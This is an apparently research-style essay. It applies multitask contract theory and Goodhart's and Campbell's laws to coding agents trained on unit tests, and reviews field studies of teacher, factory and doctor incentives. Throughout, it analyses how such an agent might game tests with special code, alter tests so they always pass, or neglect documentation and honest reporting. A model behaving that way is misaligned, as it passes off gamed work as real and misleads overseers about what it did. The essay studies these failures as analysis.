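f·g is still 1, but |g|² rises from 1 to 5. The best b therefore falls from 1 to 0.2, and the share of the first best falls from 25% to 5%. The agent supplies 0.2 units of the bug fix and 0.4 units of special code.

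Leaving b at 1 would be much worse. The agent would then supply one unit of the bug fix and two units of special code, at a cost of 2.5, for work worth 1. The joint surplus would be −1.5, so the parties would do better with no incentive. In this example, the same holds for any b above 0.4.

Closing the loophole can help more than widening the score. The share would return to 25% if the principal made the special code impossible, but would rise only to about 17% if the principal left it possible and added the interface to the score.

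Holmström and Milgrom note in a footnote that their model can include manipulation. If manipulating the measure wastes resources, the best incentive balances this waste against the useful work the incentive produces. They add that, for a suitable cost of manipulation, the best incentives are identical to those in their model with noise.

Suppose the agent can raise its score by m at a cost of m²/(2k), where a larger k makes manipulation easier. With a bonus rate of b, the agent chooses m = bk, which wastes ½kb². The risk premium in the 1991 model was ½rσ²b². If k equals rσ², the two losses are equal at every bonus rate, so both models have the same best bonus. In the coding example, k is 4, and the 1991 single-task formula gives 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, as before.

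Like noise, gaming therefore makes the best incentive weaker. Because gaming wastes effort, it has this effect whatever the agent's attitude to risk, while noise matters only if the agent dislikes risk.

### What happens to the unmeasured duties

In the cosine calculation for unit tests alone, the agent does no work on the interface, the documentation or the honest report, but it would do none without a bonus either. The cost function makes even the first bit of effort unpleasant, so the agent does no willing work that the bonus could displace. These duties go undone in the model, but that isn't neglect by the definition used here.

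The model also assumes that working on one duty, such as the bug fix, doesn't make another, such as documentation, any harder. Gibbons warns that this assumption leaves out the potentially important case in which actions compete for the agent's attention. Under it, even if the agent willingly supplied one unit of every duty, a bonus for the bug fix would leave the other three at one unit. For a bonus to displace willing work, the tasks must also be substitutes.

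The reason to weaken the incentive therefore differs between the two models. In the 1991 model, a weaker incentive can bring back willing work on a competing task. In the distortion model, its only benefit is less waste, and it also reduces useful work on the measured criteria. An unmeasured duty has a zero in g, so it doesn't affect the best b. The best b is therefore 1 when the tests cover only the bug fix, even though they miss three valuable duties.

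A principal may be able to choose an agent who does the unmeasured work willingly. Chaigneau (2026) models firms that both select managers and set their pay, and finds that firms do best with managers who favor the parts of performance that are hard to measure. The firm can then tie pay strongly to the well-measured parts and rely on the manager's preferences to prevent neglect of the rest. Chaigneau suggests this could explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who share those goals but tie little of their pay to them.

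Neither the 1991 model nor the cosine model describes lasting damage to the measurement. In both, the agent chooses its effort once, and the rule that turns effort into a score stays fixed, whereas damage would change that rule. If a coding agent altered the tests so that they always passed, every entry in g would become zero, and no bonus could produce useful work. Training on those tests would also stop, since every attempt would get the same score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* conjectures about when agents would begin to degrade their own evaluation.

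### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Discussions of flawed scores often cite two older laws from outside contract theory. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated his in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In the early 1970s, the authorities had hoped to control money growth through its past relationship with interest rates and income, but the relationship broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

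Goodhart's original law covers all three failures without distinguishing between them. Suppose that, in code written by people, passing the tests usually goes with good documentation, because careful programmers do both. If training then rewards only passing the tests, this regularity could collapse because the agent neglects documentation, writes special code for the tests or alters the tests. The law predicts the collapse but not its cause, so it doesn't help in choosing whether to weaken the incentive, close a loophole or protect the test files.

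Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, was more specific in a 1976 paper. Under his law, the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Corruption of the indicator covers gaming and damage to the measurement. Distortion of the activity includes neglect, although gaming can distort it too.

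Campbell's examples include a program in Texarkana that paid contractors for their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors gamed the test by teaching the answers to its specific questions. He also described police departments that judged detectives by the share of crimes they solved. Detectives could improve their figures by offering leniency to burglars who confessed to additional burglaries, even ones the burglars might not have committed. This damaged the crime records. It also distorted justice, because a burglar who confessed to more crimes could get a lighter sentence.

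## Do people paid on a measure neglect the rest?

People paid on a measure sometimes neglect the rest of the job, but often they don't. In most of the school programs described here, unrewarded outcomes stayed about the same or improved. The clearer cases of neglect come from factories and health care.

To detect neglect, researchers need an outcome that the principal wants but does not reward. They also need to estimate what would have happened to it without the incentive. If the incentive raises the rewarded outcome, the unrewarded one can do any of three things:

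- fall, which is displacement
- stay flat, which means the gains are narrow
- rise as well, which is spillover

When tasks are substitutes, Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts neglect in the form of displacement. When work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, it predicts narrow gains. An outcome that improves from year to year can still show displacement if it would have improved faster without the incentive.

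### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a program in rural western Kenya that ran in 1998 and 1999. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers of grades 4 to 8 in 50 schools, chosen at random from a group of 100. The prizes depended on the school's average score in the district's government exams. They ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. There were enough prizes for 24 of the 50 schools.

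The charity didn't want teachers to push weak pupils out of school, so it counted every pupil who was enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam received 15 points out of 100, less than the 25 or so that guessing would earn. A pupil who missed the English essay received zero.

By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the comparison schools. (The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile.) But about two-thirds of the gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils scored 38 on average, while the formula counted an absent pupil as about 13, the average of six scores of 15 and a zero. The share of pupils taking the exams rose by 7 percentage points, adding 0.07 × (38 − 13), or roughly 1.8 points, to a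 school's average. Better marks among those who took the exams added about one point.

The charity had designed the penalty to keep children in school, but the dropout rate did not change. Instead, teachers persuaded children who were already enrolled to take the exam. This raised the score without teaching anyone anything, so it was close to gaming.

To see whether pupils had learned more, the charity also gave them its own tests, which didn't count toward the prizes. In the second year these covered English and math and were mostly fill-in-the-blank, while nearly all the government exams were multiple choice. Adjusted for earlier scores, the program's effect was 0.14 standard deviations on the government exams and −0.02 on the charity's tests. On the charity's English test, pupils in the prize schools also did better on the harder multiple-choice questions, relative to the fill-in-the-blank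 ones. Their teachers had probably taught them exam technique, such as never leaving a multiple-choice question blank.

The teachers' behavior fits this explanation. Headmasters in the prize schools reported more exam-preparation sessions. But teachers were no more likely to come to school, in an area where they were absent about 20% of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said the program had made them set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference.

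These gains are narrow. Glewwe and colleagues found no negative effects on broader outcomes, which might have appeared if effort on narrow skills had replaced effort on broad ones. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule such effects out. The standard error on the charity's tests implies a 95% range from about −0.14 to +0.11, so moderate displacement and moderate spillover are both possible. The difference between the effects on the two sets of exams is also not statistically significant.

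### High-stakes tests in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. If the school didn't improve, its staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 also had to reach a minimum standard in reading and math, or attend summer school and try again. Those who failed a second time repeated the year.

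Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago's results with the city's earlier trend and with those of other large Midwestern cities. Relative to the other cities, Chicago's math scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations and reading by about 0.25. The whole district adopted the policy at once, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group. But Chicago's scores had moved similarly to the other cities' until 1996, so the policy plausibly caused the later divergence.

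Pupils also took a state exam in the same subjects, but its results did not affect promotion or probation. State scores in Chicago continued to rise, but no faster than before, so the gains did not carry over to this exam. After Jacob adjusted for the earlier trend and for differences between schools and districts, the policy appeared to have had a slight negative effect on state scores.

The result closest to displacement came from Chicago's best schools, where state scores dropped by about 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in math. The threat of probation is unlikely to explain this, because more than 40% of the pupils in these schools had been reaching national norms in reading, far above the 15% cutoff. The state exam also had stakes. Newspapers compared schools by their results, and in 1995 the state began using them to put weak schools on a watch list. Jacob suggests that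 before then, schools may have regarded the state exam as the important one. Some of the drop could therefore come from schools shifting attention from one official test to another.

Pupils in 1994, 1996 and 1998 answered identical questions on the city's test, so their results can be compared by type of question. In math, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones. Pupils improved little, if at all, on word problems with several steps. In reading, the gains were similar for every type of question but larger toward the end of the test, at 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions and 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob takes this as a sign that pupils kept concentrating for longer. If so, that part of the gain came from effort on the day and is little evidence of how teachers divided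 their time.

Science and social studies did not count toward probation or promotion. Scores in both subjects rose, but the gains in math and reading were two to four times larger. Jacob describes this as teachers shifting away from the low-stakes subjects. But the smaller rise is evidence of displacement only if science would have improved more without the policy. His results for weak pupils are more suggestive. Their gains were at least as large as their classmates' in math and reading, but significantly smaller in science and social studies. Schools may have taken time from science to prepare these pupils for the tests that counted.

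Jacob also cites a survey in Kentucky by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, which is closer to direct evidence of neglect because it looked at teaching time rather than pupils' scores. The state tested math in some grades and science in others, and elementary teachers shifted time toward the subject tested in their grade.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A teacher also divides attention among pupils. If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, helping a child who will fail anyway, or one who is certain to pass, does not raise the rating. The rating therefore does not measure a teacher's work with the weakest and strongest pupils, even though they take the same test as everyone else.

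In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied test scores in Chicago after the 1996 reforms and again after No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law that judged schools by their test results. After both reforms, reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range but not among the weakest. These gains were also narrow, but they don't show that the weakest pupils learned less than before.

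Jacob found a similar pattern. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below them. But gains differed considerably more between schools than between pupils in the same school, and the weakest schools gained most. He concludes that schools responded mainly as a whole rather than by singling out individual children.

### Inflated scores and cheating

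A test covers only a sample of a subject. If teachers concentrate on that sample, scores can rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, which is known as score inflation. For example, if a math test always includes fractions and never estimation, a class that practices only fractions will appear to have improved at math in general. Koretz has argued that a gain is meaningful only if it also appears on other measures of the same subject. Glewwe and colleagues report that he estimated an incentive program in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but had much smaller effects on another test.

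Kentucky's gains were therefore mostly narrow. Inflated scores are misleading, but they aren't proof of neglect, because the class that practiced fractions may know as much about estimation as it would have without the practice.

Some schools raised their scores by changing who took the test. In Chicago, many pupils in special education were exempt, or took the test without their scores counting. Jacob estimates that by 1998 the policy had increased the share of pupils in special education by one to three percentage points, a relative increase of 14% to 24%. Among the sixth-graders most at risk of placement, the weakest schools increased placements by 50%, while the best schools did not increase them. Schools also held back more children in grades where the promotion rule did not apply. The share of second-graders held back doubled in 1997, which gave those children an extra year before the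 third-grade test. Some pupils in both groups may have benefited from the extra help or time, so this may not all have been gaming.

Other responses were plainly gaming. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the city introduced high-stakes testing. Among other signs, they looked for suspicious runs of questions that every pupil in a class had answered correctly. But they estimated that the increase in cheating could explain only a tiny part of Chicago's gains. David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on test days.

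These cases confirm that people respond to a score, as the multitask model assumes. But they concern how schools raised the score, not what happened to unrewarded work, so none of them is an example of displacement, narrow gains or spillover. For example, a teacher who changes a few answers after an exam may have taught exactly as before.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found that pupils improved in subjects that didn't count toward their teachers' bonuses. The study randomly assigned a representative sample of 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh to three groups. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils' progress. In another 100, all teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 offered no bonus.

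The bonus was 500 rupees, then about $11, for each percentage point of improvement in pupils' average scores in math and Telugu, the local language. In the first year, the first five points didn't count, because pupils had taken the initial tests just after the summer vacation and had probably forgotten some of what they had learned. Muralidharan and Sundararaman set the rate so that the average bonus would be about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

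Muralidharan and Sundararaman designed the program to avoid what had gone wrong in places like Chicago. The bonus depended on the average improvement of all pupils, so teachers had no pass mark to focus on. A pupil who took the initial test but missed the final one was counted as making no improvement, or in the second year as losing five points. Outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and supervised the marking. The teams still found two cases of cheating in the second year, which the researchers left out of the results.

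After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in math and 0.17 higher in Telugu than those in the comparison schools. Pupils at every initial level, including the weakest, gained at least 0.1 standard deviations on average.

Pupils in grades 3 to 5 also took tests in science and social studies, which did not affect the bonus. In the first year, schools heard about these tests only a week beforehand. In the second, they knew the tests would take place but would not count. At the end of that year, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies.

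There were also signs of broader learning in the rewarded subjects. About 30% of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both these and questions that resembled textbook exercises. They also did better on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test and on questions that were not multiple-choice. Exam technique may have helped a little in Telugu, where the second-year gain was 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the others.

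As in Kenya, the bonus didn't improve attendance, and about a quarter of teachers were absent whether or not they could earn one. Classroom observers saw no difference between the groups either. In interviews, however, teachers in the bonus schools were more likely to say they had taught extra classes outside school hours (16%, compared with 5% in the other schools), given practice tests (30% and 14%) and assigned extra homework (42% and 20%). The Kenyan teachers' claims about homework are a reason to be careful with such answers, but pupils in Andhra Pradesh whose teachers reported extra work generally did gain more, which makes the answers more believable.

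Muralidharan and Sundararaman concluded that the schools had done nothing different in science and social studies, the unrewarded subjects, and that pupils did better in them because they had become better at math and especially at reading. After allowing for pupils' progress in math and Telugu, they found that the remaining effect of the bonus was about zero in social studies and −0.05 standard deviations in science.

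A pupil who reads better can learn more science from the same lesson, or even from a slightly shorter one, so the unrewarded score could rise despite some neglect. The estimate of −0.05 is only weak evidence of neglect, because it was barely distinguishable from zero and depended on a statistical adjustment as well as on the random assignment. Either way, the result was good for the pupils and for a principal who cares about what they learn.

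This complementarity was in the pupils' learning rather than in the teachers' cost of effort, so it also doesn't raise the best bonus in Holmström and Milgrom's formula.

### Why did the results in India and Kenya differ?

Fewer than half of the Kenyan schools could win a prize, so the average across all 50 schools was only about $18 per teacher, or roughly 15% of a month's salary. The Indian bonus was 3% of annual salary, or about 36% of a month's. The Kenyan program also rewarded whole schools rather than individual teachers. In Andhra Pradesh, individual and group bonuses performed equally well in the first year, but after two years individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and group bonuses by 0.15.

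Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teachers may respond to a limited group incentive with measures that take little effort, such as exam practice, and that only a strong individual incentive may make a more thorough change worthwhile. If so, a weaker incentive could produce narrower gains, which would count against the general rule some might draw from the 1991 model, that weaker incentives protect unrewarded work. But neither experiment tested this directly.

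The tests also differed. Kenya's government exams had a familiar, mostly multiple-choice format, so teachers could raise scores by drilling. The Indian tests mixed different kinds of questions and seldom repeated old ones, so teachers there had more reason to teach the subject instead of drilling. Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that good teaching and exam preparation may not be very different in India, where exams are central to schooling. In that case, even a teacher who thinks only of the bonus will teach much of what those paying it want.

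The two studies also measured different unrewarded outcomes. The Kenyan prizes depended on exams in all the main subjects, so there was no unrewarded subject that better reading could improve. Glewwe and colleagues instead tested whether pupils could use their English and math in another format. The closest comparison in India is the conceptual questions, on which pupils did improve. So complementary subjects explain the gains in science and social studies, but they can't explain the whole difference between the two countries.

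Teachers in both places had slack, time when they could have been working but weren't, so they could work harder for a bonus without taking time from other duties. Muralidharan and Sundararaman adapt the multitask model to show this. They assume that teachers have a norm for their total effort and feel uncomfortable if they fall below it. If the norm is high, a bonus may mostly redirect work that teachers would have done anyway. If it is low, teachers would have done little work without the bonus, and the extra effort can easily outweigh any harm from concentrating on the test. They argue that the norm was low in India, where an earlier national survey had found a quarter of teachers absent and fewer than half engaged in any teaching activity.

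But teachers in the Kenyan schools were absent nearly as often. Slack may explain why neither experiment found displacement, but it doesn't explain why only the Indian one found spillover. The format of the tests may explain this better, and the size and form of the bonus could also have contributed. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the largest plausible effect on the charity's tests in Kenya is nearly as big as the gain in science in Andhra Pradesh.

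Two randomized trials, one in New York and one in Tennessee, found that performance pay had no effect on pupils' learning. They provide little evidence about neglect, because if a bonus doesn't change what teachers do for the rewarded outcome, it is unlikely to take their attention away from anything else.

### Factories, nursing homes and doctors

Quantity and quality can conflict more directly in a factory, where a worker who spends longer on each item makes fewer. Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka tested this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. They offered a bonus for quantity and measured quality separately. Among workers who normally earned a flat wage, output rose substantially and quality fell sharply, which is displacement. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose only a little and quality didn't change.

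The difference between the two groups fits the 1991 model well. Workers on a flat wage had no financial reason to rush, so they willingly put effort into quality, which the bonus could then shift toward quantity. Workers on a piece rate already had a reason to favor quantity. If they had cut back on care before the experiment began, they would have had less of that effort left to shift when a bonus was added.

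Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied US nursing homes after the federal government began publishing some measures of their quality. The homes improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. This is also displacement, although the incentive was the homes' reputation with potential residents and their families rather than a bonus.

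In 2004, the British government began paying general practitioners for meeting quality-of-care targets. Tim Doran and colleagues compared 23 rewarded aspects of care with 19 unrewarded ones in 148 English practices. In the program's first year, most of the rewarded aspects improved faster than before, while the unrewarded ones kept to their earlier trend. By the third year, the unrewarded ones had fallen significantly below that trend. The researchers concluded that the payments had slightly harmed unrewarded care.

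Unrewarded care was still better than before the program and fell short only of the projected trend. Doran and colleagues had no comparison group of similar practices without the payments, and improvement can slow for other reasons. For example, a practice that already gives a treatment to most of the patients who need it has less room to improve. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of displacement than the factory experiment.

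### When people neglected unrewarded work

| Study | What the incentive rewarded | Unrewarded outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glewwe and colleagues, Kenya | Government exams | A different test of English and math | Narrow gains |
| Jacob, Chicago | The city's reading and math test | The state's reading and math test | Narrow gains overall, possible displacement in the best schools |
| Neal and Schanzenbach, Chicago | Pupils who reached the standard | Scores of the weakest pupils | Narrow gains |
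| Koretz, Kentucky | The state's test | Another test | Mostly narrow gains |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman, Andhra Pradesh | Math and Telugu | Science and social studies | Spillover |
| Hong and colleagues, Chinese factories | Quantity | Quality | Displacement among workers on a flat wage |
| Lu, American nursing homes | Published quality measures | Unpublished quality measures | Displacement |
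| Doran and colleagues, English doctors | Targets for care | Other aspects of care | Small displacement, compared with the earlier trend |

Rewarded work most clearly displaced unrewarded work where the two competed for the same time. A factory worker can save time on an item by taking less care over it. The Kenyan and Indian teachers could add preparation sessions outside normal lessons, so they didn't have to take time from anything else they taught.

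For an incentive to cause neglect, workers must also already be doing some of the unrewarded work. The factory workers paid some attention to quality while on a flat wage, and quality fell when the bonus arrived. The Kenyan teachers were often absent before the program and just as often absent during it. A principal who sees no decline in an unrewarded duty should therefore check how much of it people did before the incentive.

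Even when people give less attention to an unrewarded duty, the results may not get worse. The risk is lower if success at the rewarded work also contributes to that duty. Better reading helped pupils in Andhra Pradesh with science, for example, but faster assembly doesn't make a product more reliable.

Short studies may miss neglect because people take time to learn how an incentive works. Some Kenyan teachers didn't fully realize until the first prize ceremony that absent pupils had lowered their chances of winning. In the English practices, unrewarded care did not fall significantly below its trend until the third year. All five school studies in the table also measured learning by test scores, although the researchers in Kenya and India recorded teachers' attendance and classroom practices too. None of the five measured curiosity or creative thinking, the qualities that opponents of incentive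 pay for teachers most feared losing.

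## Which of the model's assumptions fit a trained language-model agent?

Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that the worker works willingly fits a trained language model fairly well, because the model already follows many instructions before the training in question begins. Their other assumptions about the worker fit badly. A language model has no obvious counterpart to tiredness, it can't turn the job down, and training doesn't make it averse to risk. The multitask problem can still arise, but only if something other than tiredness makes the duties compete.

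### Pay, effort and private cost

The worker's pay corresponds to the agent's reward in training. A developer can also state a scoring rule in the prompt, such as ten points for every test passed, and the agent then reads about its reward as a worker reads about pay in a contract.

In the 1991 model, pay also includes a salary, which gets the worker to accept the job. Training has no equivalent. The algorithm subtracts the other attempts' average score from each attempt's score, so adding 5 points to every score has no effect. If one attempt passes and the other three fail, the passing attempt gets 6 − 5 = 1 with the added points and 1 − 0 = 1 without them.

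The developer doesn't have to pay the language model a salary, because the language model can't refuse the job. It can write that it declines to fix the bug, but the grader scores that attempt like any other. The tests fail, and if another attempt passes, training makes declining less likely. An employer has to raise the salary to keep a worker if the bonus scheme makes the job riskier or more tiring, but the developer has no such expense.

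An agent's effort corresponds roughly to tokens, steps and running time. The developer can record all of these, so the agent's effort is less hidden than a teacher's. Someone could read every transcript to see whether the agent checked the public interface before changing the code. That duty goes unmeasured because the grader doesn't read the transcripts, and reading thousands of them takes a lot of work.

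The assumption of a private cost of effort fits worst. In the 1991 model, the worker bears the cost C(t), whereas the developer pays for a language model's tokens. Nothing in the training procedure requires the work to be unpleasant for the language model. The nearest equivalent is a KL penalty for moving away from the language model's earlier behavior.

A conflict of interest can arise even without a private cost. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note that a worker has wants of her own, whereas a designer sets an AI agent's goal, so in principle the designer and the agent have nothing to disagree about. They argue that conflict still appears when the reward differs from what people want, because the agent can then earn a high reward while serving them badly. The reward itself can therefore create a conflict that, with a worker, exists before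 the contract is written.

Risk aversion has no counterpart in training because the method described earlier responds, on average, only to the average score. If one way of working always scores 0.5 and another scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, training on average favors neither. Methods that also rescale the differences between scores can favor one of them. Noise makes training slower and less reliable, but it doesn't create a risk premium. The arguments for weak incentives that depend on risk therefore don't apply, but the argument for the home contractor's fixed wage doesn't depend on risk.

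### Does the agent aim at its score?

The worker in the 1991 model knows the bonus rate and chooses her effort accordingly. An AI agent might also anticipate a score and act to raise it, or it might have habits that past scores have strengthened. *Two notions of a goal* draws this distinction. People learn from feedback while they choose actions, but if an agent's training stops at a cutoff, feedback shapes it only before deployment.

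The same essay discusses AI alignment researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that trained agents don't generally try to obtain reward. Turner points out that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those. The robot could later find out how the button works and still not want to press it. Similarly, a coding agent may have acquired habits that pass tests without wanting a high score.

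*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection to this view from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models also differ from the robot because they have read about graders and rewards before this training starts. An agent may therefore reason early in training that the tests check only certain dates. If a high score follows, training strengthens that reasoning, as it would any other reasoning that led to a high score.

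The 1991 model can be useful even if Turner is right. Economists use a utility function to predict what a worker does, whatever she is thinking. If training keeps making high-scoring behavior more probable, the agent may come to behave as if it were choosing actions to maximize its score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* makes a similar simplification by treating the agent as the optimizer.

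This "as if" description fails when the agent never tries the best-scoring behavior, because training can only strengthen behavior that occurs. It also fails when the scoring rule changes. In the 1991 model, removing the reward undoes neglect, so the teacher in the earlier example goes straight back to two units of effort on each task when the bonus ends. A trained agent's neglect continues after training ends, because its parameters, and so its habits, stay the same.

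If the prompt states the scoring rule, the agent can respond to it without further training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which some language models, acting as principals, chose between incentive, trust and bonus contracts, while others, acting as agents, chose how much costly effort to make. The models favored enforceable incentive contracts over those based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behavior closer to what economic theory predicts. Language models can therefore respond to stated payoffs somewhat as the theory predicts, but a coding agent is not normally given a rule that states what effort costs.

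### Why would an agent do work that nobody scores?

Before it is trained on unit tests, a language model that already follows instructions will often document its code when told to. This resembles the work that the agent in the 1991 model does willingly. The bonus in that model doesn't change the cost function that makes the agent willing, but training on unit tests adjusts the same parameters that lead the language model to document its code, so it can gradually remove this behavior.

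This willingness may also not be directed toward the current principal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* summarizes work by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave language models an online shopping task in which principals had competing objectives. They found that stronger adherence to earlier alignment training could override the immediate user's preference.

Holmström and Milgrom also assume that an indifferent agent follows the principal's wishes. But if the coding agent cared only about its score, it would have no reason to choose a documented fix over an undocumented one when both score 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this kind of agent. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains a company's software and might earn reward for each unit test passed. When several policies do equally well, the paper's agent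 chooses by a fixed numbering of the possible results, which ignores the designer's wishes. The numbering is a mathematical convenience, but it shows that maximizing reward does not by itself make an indifferent agent do what the principal wants.

An agent shaped by past scores is more likely to obey than one that wants only a high score. Because the two versions tie, training does not favor either, and an earlier habit of following the instruction can persist. The assumption of obedience is therefore more plausible if Turner is right about how reward works.

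People also do unscored work because of norms that aren't in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts leave gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, careful design takes effort, and some of what they care about can't yet be turned into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

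To show how norms fill these gaps, they imagine a person paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel guilty. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has none of these reasons and knocks the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. An AI system would need to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful, and treat that judgment as a reason to avoid them.

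The robot is not much like a current language model, which has learned a great deal about human norms from text and might well avoid the vase unprompted. But Liu and colleagues found that language models given partial instructions don't reliably fill in the gaps. The person carrying boxes is also paid for each box but still risks a penalty if she breaks the vase. A language model rewarded in training only for moving boxes faces no such penalty, so if walking around the vase means moving fewer boxes, training will tend to weaken the habit of avoiding it.

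### What makes duties compete if effort is not unpleasant?

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares how a worker's effort on one task affects the difficulty of another to constraints that tie together different aspects of an AI system's output. An agent's duties can therefore compete even if the agent doesn't get tired. The effect of training on an unmeasured duty depends on whether doing that duty changes the agent's chance of a high score.

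An illustrative calculation shows how this works. Suppose the coding agent writes documentation with probability d. Its average score is S₁ when it does and S₀ when it doesn't, so its overall average is dS₁ + (1 − d)S₀. If a single parameter z sets the probability through the standard formula d = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), training changes z, on average, in proportion to:

d(1 − d)(S₁ − S₀)

The difference S₁ − S₀ has the same role as the cross term C₁₂ for a worker, but with the opposite sign. Documentation becomes rarer if the difference is negative, which means the duties compete, and more common if it is positive. If the agent always documents, d(1 − d) is zero because there are no undocumented attempts for training to reinforce.

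Documentation keeps declining as long as S₁ − S₀ is negative, whereas the teacher in the earlier example cut back on discussion only until its marginal cost equaled its reward again. A small difference in scores could therefore lead to almost complete neglect if training lasted long enough and nothing else maintained the habit. In practice the difference may shrink, for example because the agent learns to document more quickly.

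Duties can compete for a limited budget of tokens or time. Suppose 60% of attempts fix the bug, but writing documentation pushes one in ten of these over the limit, and the grader gives no credit for attempts that overrun. Then S₀ is 0.6 and S₁ is 0.54. If d is 0.8, the expression equals 0.16 × (−0.06), or about −0.01. With a more generous limit, no attempt would overrun and S₀ and S₁ would be equal, so a budget makes duties compete only when the agent comes close to using it up.

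Duties can also compete because no single action satisfies both, no matter how many tokens the agent has. Suppose the quickest way to fix the leap-year bug changes what another public function returns. The tests never call that function, but other people's programs do. If repairs that leave its output unchanged pass the tests less often, training favors changing it. Reporting honestly doesn't conflict with passing the unit tests, because they don't check the report. It would conflict with scoring well if the grader were another AI model that deducted points for every failure the agent admitted.

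A length penalty, which deducts points for long output, lowers the score of attempts that include documentation even when the agent is far from its limit. Suppose all four attempts pass, and two include documentation and lose 0.03 points each for it. The documented attempts score 0.97 and the others score 1. After subtracting the average of the other three, the algorithm gives each documented attempt −0.02 and each undocumented one +0.02. Without the penalty, all four would have scored 1, and the comparison would not have changed the agent's behavior. Documentation declines here because of the length penalty, so weakening only the reward for passing tests would not restore it.

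A reward for brevity may undermine even a duty that has its own reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that receives one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping its response below a length of 200. The paper explains that the main reward is often harder to obtain than the secondary one, so training on their sum can raise the secondary reward while lowering the main one. Documentation in the coding example has no reward, so it would be even less protected.

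The same parameters produce the code, the documentation and the report. An update that makes passing code more probable therefore also changes how the agent writes, even if documentation has no effect on the score. Documentation improves if the update also favors careful explanation and gets worse if it favors terse output. The direction of this effect is hard to predict, and nothing in the 1991 model corresponds to it.

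### What should happen to the coding agent's duties?

Leaving interference aside, the prediction for each duty depends on how it relates to passing the tests.

| Relation to passing the tests | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The duty competes | The quickest repair changes the public interface | Neglect, which gets worse as training continues |
| The duty makes no difference | Documentation, with tokens to spare and no length penalty | The earlier habit persists or drifts in no consistent direction |
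| The duty helps | Writing down which repairs have already failed, for an honest report | The duty improves without a reward of its own |

Timing helps distinguish these cases. Notes the agent takes for its report while working can keep it from repeating a failed repair. Documentation it writes after finishing the code can't help the code pass the tests, but can still lower the agent's score through a token limit or length penalty.

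Drift occurs because each update uses only a few attempts. If the only attempt that passes happens to lack documentation, training makes documentation slightly less probable, and on another task the opposite may happen. If training were repeated several times, documentation should therefore become more common in some runs and less common in others. A decline in nearly every run would suggest competition or interference. If the decline disappeared when the developer raised the token limit, the token budget was probably the cause.

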